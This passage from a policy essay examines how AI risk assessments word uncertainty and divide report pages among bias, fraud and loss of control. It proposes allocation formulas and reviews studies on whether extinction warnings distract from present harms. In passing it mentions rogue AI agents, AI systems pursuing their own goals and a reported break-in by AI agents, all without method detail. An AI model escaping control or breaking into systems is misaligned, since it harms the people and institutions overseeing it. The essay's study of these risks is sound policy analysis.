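None of these experiments tested "could", which has no official range. If readers treat it in the same way, this cautious wording may lead them to doubt that AI fraud will continue, which is practically certain, and to take a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe for something like one in three. Readers may also adjust their interpretation to how bad the outcome would be, as Mastrandrea and colleagues point out, so it is hard to predict how far "could" would mislead them about loss of control.

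### How the AI assessments word the three risks

Neither AI assessment hedges every risk alike. The current editions describe the test risks as follows.

| | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | No section | "Evidence is growing" that poorly designed or tested systems can contribute to discrimination |
| Fraud | Well documented, but with little systematic data on how common or severe it is | Advanced AI "may allow" novices to commit it |
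| Loss of control | Beyond current systems, with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity" | A risk that "grows significantly" as systems gain more agency |

The Safety Report does well in this comparison. Even in their summary, Bengio and colleagues distinguish risks that already cause documented harm from others that are more uncertain but could be severe. They state firmly that fraud using AI exists, but say nobody has measured its scale properly. For loss of control, they treat likelihood and severity separately, and trace experts' disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them. They also discuss gaps in the evidence for each risk.

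The Safety Report fails to give its probability words fixed meanings. Bengio and colleagues write that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", and that safety measures "will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents". The first claim is a forecast that could turn out wrong, while the second is close to certain, since such incidents already happen. Because "likely" describes both, a reader cannot tell whether it means 66% or 99%.

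The United Nations panel does vary its hedges, but they don't follow the evidence. In its summary, the panel mentions fraud only in a sentence about what novices may become able to do, alongside biotechnology and disinformation. In the paragraph before, the panel states plainly that criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, and it could have written the same about fraud. The sentence about novices is not false, but someone who read only the summary might think that AI fraud had yet to begin.

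On loss of control, where the evidence is weakest, the members write without a hedge that the risk grows significantly as AI systems gain agency. They may well be right about the direction, but readers cannot tell from this how large the risk is. A probability doubles whether it rises from 0.01% to 0.02% or from 10% to 20%.

The members could have shown the range of opinion on loss of control, as they did for the economy. They report forecasts of AI's contribution to productivity that start below 1% over ten years, a scenario of full automation in which output rises roughly tenfold, and the median from a large survey of experts. For loss of control they give no estimate and do not mention that experts disagree about its likelihood, although several groups of forecasters had published figures for AI catastrophes.

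Bengio and colleagues define no scale of confidence in their summary or introduction, where a reader would look for one, and the United Nations panel's members define none in their main text. The closest thing to a grading in the panel's report is its list of evidence gaps. Loss of control is not on that list, so a reader could reasonably infer that the members are confident about it.

Budescu and colleagues wrote their recommendations for the climate panel and "other similar efforts", a description that fits both AI assessments. They ask authors to pair every probability term with numbers, narrow the range where the evidence allows, and say where the uncertainty comes from. The United Nations panel could adopt these practices in its 2027 report, although its members might often have to report only the state of the evidence and their disagreement for a risk as disputed as loss of control.

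The same researchers also ask authors to define each event precisely before giving its probability, which would take some work for loss of control. In their summary, Bengio and colleagues describe it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", but in the section itself they require that regaining control be either extremely costly or impossible. Suppose engineers knew how to remove a rogue agent from a country's computers, but the work would take months and cost billions. That would count as a loss of control under the second definition but probably not under the first. Two experts who put the probability of loss of control at 1% and 10% might therefore have different events in mind.

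## Rules that combine the principles

Writers can use careful wording to show a minister how sure they are about each risk, but they still have to decide how much space to give each one. Bias, fraud and loss of control rank as follows under each principle, with an equals sign marking a tie.

| Principle | Order | Disputed number behind the order |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of evidence | Bias, fraud, loss of control | None |
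| Strength of evidence that the harm is already happening | Bias = fraud, loss of control | None |
| Probability | Bias = fraud, loss of control | None |
| Severity | Loss of control, then bias and fraud in no agreed order | How likely an outcome must be to count as a reasonable worst case, and how to compare rights with money |
| Expected harm, using the invented harm figures | Above 1% a year: loss of control, fraud, bias. From 0.2% to 1%: fraud, loss of control, bias. Below 0.2%: fraud, bias, loss of control | The yearly probability of loss of control |
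| Relevance to decisions | Regulator of leading developers: loss of control, bias, fraud. Finance ministry: fraud, bias, loss of control. Buyer of foreign systems: bias, fraud, loss of control | How much each reader counts |

Loss of control ranks first or last under almost every principle in the table. Averaging the rankings would put it near the middle, and the writers would give it a middling section that hardly any of the principles supports. It seems better to give each principle a separate role, and there are at least four ways to do that.

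### A minimum length for every risk

Suppose an editor has 60 pages, gives each of the three risks 10, and divides the other 30 in proportion to expected harm. As in the earlier invented example, bias causes 20 units of harm a year, fraud causes 100, and loss of control would cause 10,000 if it happened. For a report of *T* pages on *n* risks, with a minimum of *m* pages each,

pages for a risk = *m* + (*T* − *n* × *m*) × (its expected harm ÷ the expected harm of all the risks).

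If the yearly probability of loss of control is 0.2%, its expected harm is 20 out of a total of 140, and its section is 10 + 30 × 20/140, or about 14 pages. At 5%, its expected harm is 500 out of 620, and the section is about 34 pages.

| Yearly probability of loss of control | Bias | Fraud | Loss of control | Loss of control with no minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 14.3 | 31.4 | 14.3 | 8.6 |
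| 1% | 12.7 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| 5% | 11.0 | 14.8 | 34.2 | 48.4 |

With the minimum, two experts whose estimates differ by a factor of 25 disagree about 20 pages instead of 40. The minimum also limits the section on loss of control to 40 pages, however terrible the outcome someone imagines, because the other two risks keep at least 10 each. This limit removes most of the problem with tiny probabilities of enormous harm.

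The weakness is that the result depends on how the editor lists the risks. If she splits fraud into voice scams, fake investment schemes and blackmail, the minimums for the five entries use up 50 of the 60 pages. At a probability of 1%, the three kinds of fraud then get 34.5 pages in total instead of 23.6, and loss of control drops to 14.5, although nobody has changed an estimate. A long list also makes a generous minimum impossible. The AI Risk Repository has 24 categories, which would need 240 pages at 10 pages each. To keep half of a 60-page report for the formula, the editor would have to cut the minimum to 1.25 pages.

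### One principle for inclusion, another for length

Writers can keep the list short by using one principle to choose which risks to include and another to set the length of each section. The climate panel does something similar when it requires a body of research before including a topic, then sets page counts by other criteria.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety very broadly, and their definition could serve as a test for inclusion. They count a research project as part of the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They explicitly include both bias and harms from autonomous AI, and want people to judge the work on its merits. Under a test like this, nobody could leave bias out of an assessment by saying it belongs to another field. But nearly every risk would pass, so the assessment's writers would need a stricter test.

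The writers might include a risk if researchers have documented the harm, or if its reasonable worst case would be a national emergency. Bias and fraud would qualify because of the evidence, and loss of control because of its severity. Such a test needs only rough estimates, since a risk whose expected harm is somewhere between 40 and 400 units passes a threshold of 30 wherever in that range the true figure lies. The writers could then decide how much space to give each risk according to what readers can act on.

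The outcome depends heavily on which principle selects the risks and which sets the length of their sections. If writers include only risks with documented harm and set the lengths by severity, loss of control gets no pages. If they also accept experiments and theory as evidence, it gets the longest section. If they instead include risks by severity and set the lengths by volume of evidence, it gets the shortest.

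A threshold also leaves out any risk that falls just below it. This might have happened to AI fraud in 2022, when researchers still classed it as anticipated. Writers could soften the effect by adding one page that lists the risks that narrowly missed the threshold and the evidence that would change the decision.

### Equal sections and a table of ratings

An editor could also give each of the three risks 20 pages and rate them in a table in the summary. The table would need separate columns for evidence, probability and severity, much as the climate panel separates confidence from likelihood. Section length would then no longer suggest that one risk is more serious than another, and the many readers who read only the summary would still see every rating.

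The website for the Delphi study comes close to this. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines each risk in a sentence or two, regardless of how the experts rated it, and presents the ratings separately in charts. But the takeaways at the top of the page name only the five risks with the highest mean severity, which leaves out all three test risks. A panel could avoid this omission by printing the whole table in its summary, since even 24 rows fit on a page.

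The experts who supply the ratings agree on some more than others. When Saeri and colleagues asked who was vulnerable to each risk, they declared a consensus only if at least 90% of the answers lay within one point of the median and more than 60% lay exactly on it. The experts reached consensus 81% of the time when the median answer was "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% of the time when it was "moderately vulnerable". A table in an assessment could mark which ratings pass a test like this.

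Severity is harder to put in a single cell. The experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks such as misalignment that have no historical record to base an estimate on. One doubted that any AI tool could yet create its own goals, while another thought severe misalignment would remain probable even with safeguards, so an accurate entry for loss of control would have to be a range.

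Equal sections also suit the material badly, because the evidence on loss of control takes longer to explain than the evidence on bias. With 20 pages for each risk, writers would probably pad one section and cut another. In the formula above, a minimum of 20 pages gives equal sections, a minimum of zero gives pure weighting by expected harm, and anything in between is a compromise.

### A regular report and special ones

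The fourth arrangement spreads the work over several publications. A panel writes a broad report on a fixed schedule, with a modest section on every risk, and adds a short special report when one of them becomes urgent. The climate panel did this with its report on 1.5°C of warming. The Safety Report and the UN Panel have ended up with a looser version, in which each covers some of what the other leaves out. This arrangement lets writers respond to an incident within weeks without redoing the plan for the main report.

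Pages in separate briefs still count toward the total space a panel gives each risk. In the 60-page example, loss of control gets 39% of the report at a probability of 1%. If the panel then publishes a 20-page brief on it, loss of control gets 44 of 80 pages, or about 55%. A panel that divided its main report carefully but chose its briefs by what was in the news would undo much of that division.

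It would therefore need a definition of "urgent". A sensible definition might be that governments face a decision before the next regular report and a brief could change that decision. A break-in by AI agents could meet this definition, and so could a vote on whether employers must audit their hiring software, even if no newspaper covered the vote.

### Is attention a fixed budget?

All four rules treat a page for one risk as a page lost to the others, but readers' concern may not be divided the same way. If warnings about loss of control also made people care less about bias, a long section on loss of control would reduce attention to bias by more than its page count suggests. Britain's House of Lords has worried about this, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, saying that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from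 more immediate issues. If the warnings instead made people more alert to AI's harms in general, the section on bias would benefit.

The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In 2024 they ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They divided participants into four groups. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the fourth read none. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

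Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential and immediate harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Not every study used all three measures. As one would expect, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and third studies. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms.

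| Study | Measure of immediate harms | Change | Adjusted *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| May 2024 | Impact, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| May 2024 | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| June 2024 | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| June 2024 | Impact, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| June 2024 | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A *p*-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies. At the usual 5% threshold, about three or four would pass by chance even if all were false, so they adjusted the *p*-values upwards. The only change that clearly remained significant was an increase, the opposite of what distraction would produce. The drop in perceived impact in May came very close to the threshold, which is a reason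 not to treat the question as settled, but it did not recur in June with a larger sample. Participants in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is too strong. Participants read a handful of headlines once, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. Hoes and Gilardi also collected some rankings, but they based their test on ratings, which let people report high worry about everything at once.

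Research on other threats suggests that worry and attention change in different ways. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) used the arrival of Covid-19 as a natural experiment in the United States, Italy and China, tracking self-reported worry and attention along with news and Twitter. As Covid-19 became more prominent, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19* (2021) similarly found little decline in concern about the climate among 1,858 British people surveyed in April 2019 and again in June 2020.

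Hoes and Gilardi measured something closer to worry than to attention. A minister's reading time and the pages of a report are more like attention, so their result does not show that extra pages on loss of control take no space or reading time from the other risks.

Warnings of extinction may also fail to distract people because the warnings do not move them much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that public concern rises more when people hear about nearer harms such as losing their jobs. The press does not seem preoccupied with extinction either. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news in six regions, found that coverage leaned towards societal risks and risks to legal rights.

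### Officials, funding and laws

The critics' main complaint is about institutions, so surveys of the public cannot test it. A person can worry about both bias and loss of control without giving anything up, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on one cannot spend it on the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes this distinction. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against a simple account of distraction in individuals, but regards the effects on agendas, funding, expertise and regulation as open questions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, partly because attention to immediate harms had held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. But attention to immediate harms could have grown and still have grown less than it otherwise would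 have.

Two recent counts show what American officials write about AI. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 684 federal documents on AI, including proposals that never became law, by which risks they mention and how fully they cover each one. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one.

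| Risk | Federal documents that mention it | Share of those that describe detailed measures | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 43% | 61% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 (23%) | 39% | 44% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 26% | 0% |

Officials evidently did not stop addressing bias and fraud to focus on rogue AI. The federal figures probably understate the difference, because the collection mostly leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, such as those against fraud and discrimination. The zero for the states is striking because 48% of the research documents that Migineishvili and colleagues used for comparison mention AI that pursues its own goals.

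These counts were taken at one point in time, though, so they can't show how much officials would have written about bias if nobody had warned of extinction. A researcher could sort the federal documents by date and check whether they mentioned discrimination less often after the extinction statement of May 2023. But it would be hard to separate the statement's effect from that of the new administration, which began dismantling its predecessor's AI policies after taking office in January 2025.

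Events in the months after the statement give mixed evidence. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. At the first AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk were about misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the other covered issues ranging from elections to fairness. A crowded agenda seems to leave less room for present harms than a long document does, which is a reason to guarantee each risk a minimum amount of space in a short report.

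### Can a mixed rule justify anything?

Someone who can choose among four rules, and then choose the principles and numbers within one, can defend almost any division of pages. Suppose the chair of a panel puts the yearly probability of loss of control at 5% and has already decided to give it 30 of 60 pages. With a minimum of 13 pages, the formula above produces almost exactly 30. She could get 48 pages by dropping the minimum, or 20 by raising the minimum to 20. Each choice would look like a principle, and readers might trust the result more than they would trust a frank statement that the panel had used its judgement.

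The usual reply is that the panel can publish its rule before anyone starts drafting. Researchers already guard against the same temptation this way. Hoes and Gilardi registered their 69 hypotheses in advance and documented what they changed between studies, so readers can tell that they did not choose the distraction hypothesis after seeing the answers. A panel could publish its list of risks, the minimum length, the principle for the remaining pages and the names of the people who will estimate the probabilities. The climate panel already announces page allotments before the writing begins, so only the reasoning behind them would be new.

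Publishing the rule early does not fully solve the problem, because the chair can calculate the results privately first and propose whichever rule gives her 30 pages. It would help if one group set the rule and another supplied the estimates afterwards, and if the panel kept the same rule for several editions. A minimum that suits the advocates of one risk this year might hurt them two years later, when the estimates have changed. A determined chair could still get her way, but she would have to explain in public why the minimum is 13 pages and not 10. The first Safety Report published no rule, so nobody can ask its experts for such an explanation.

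Events will sometimes make a rule out of date. A panel that set the number of pages for each risk in the spring of 2026 would have had to decide in July what to do about the break-in at Hugging Face. It could prepare for such events by agreeing beforehand that it may move a set number of pages, perhaps five, if it publishes the reason. It would also need a rule for the summary, which could guarantee at least one sentence to every risk that has a section, with wording about the evidence specific to that risk.
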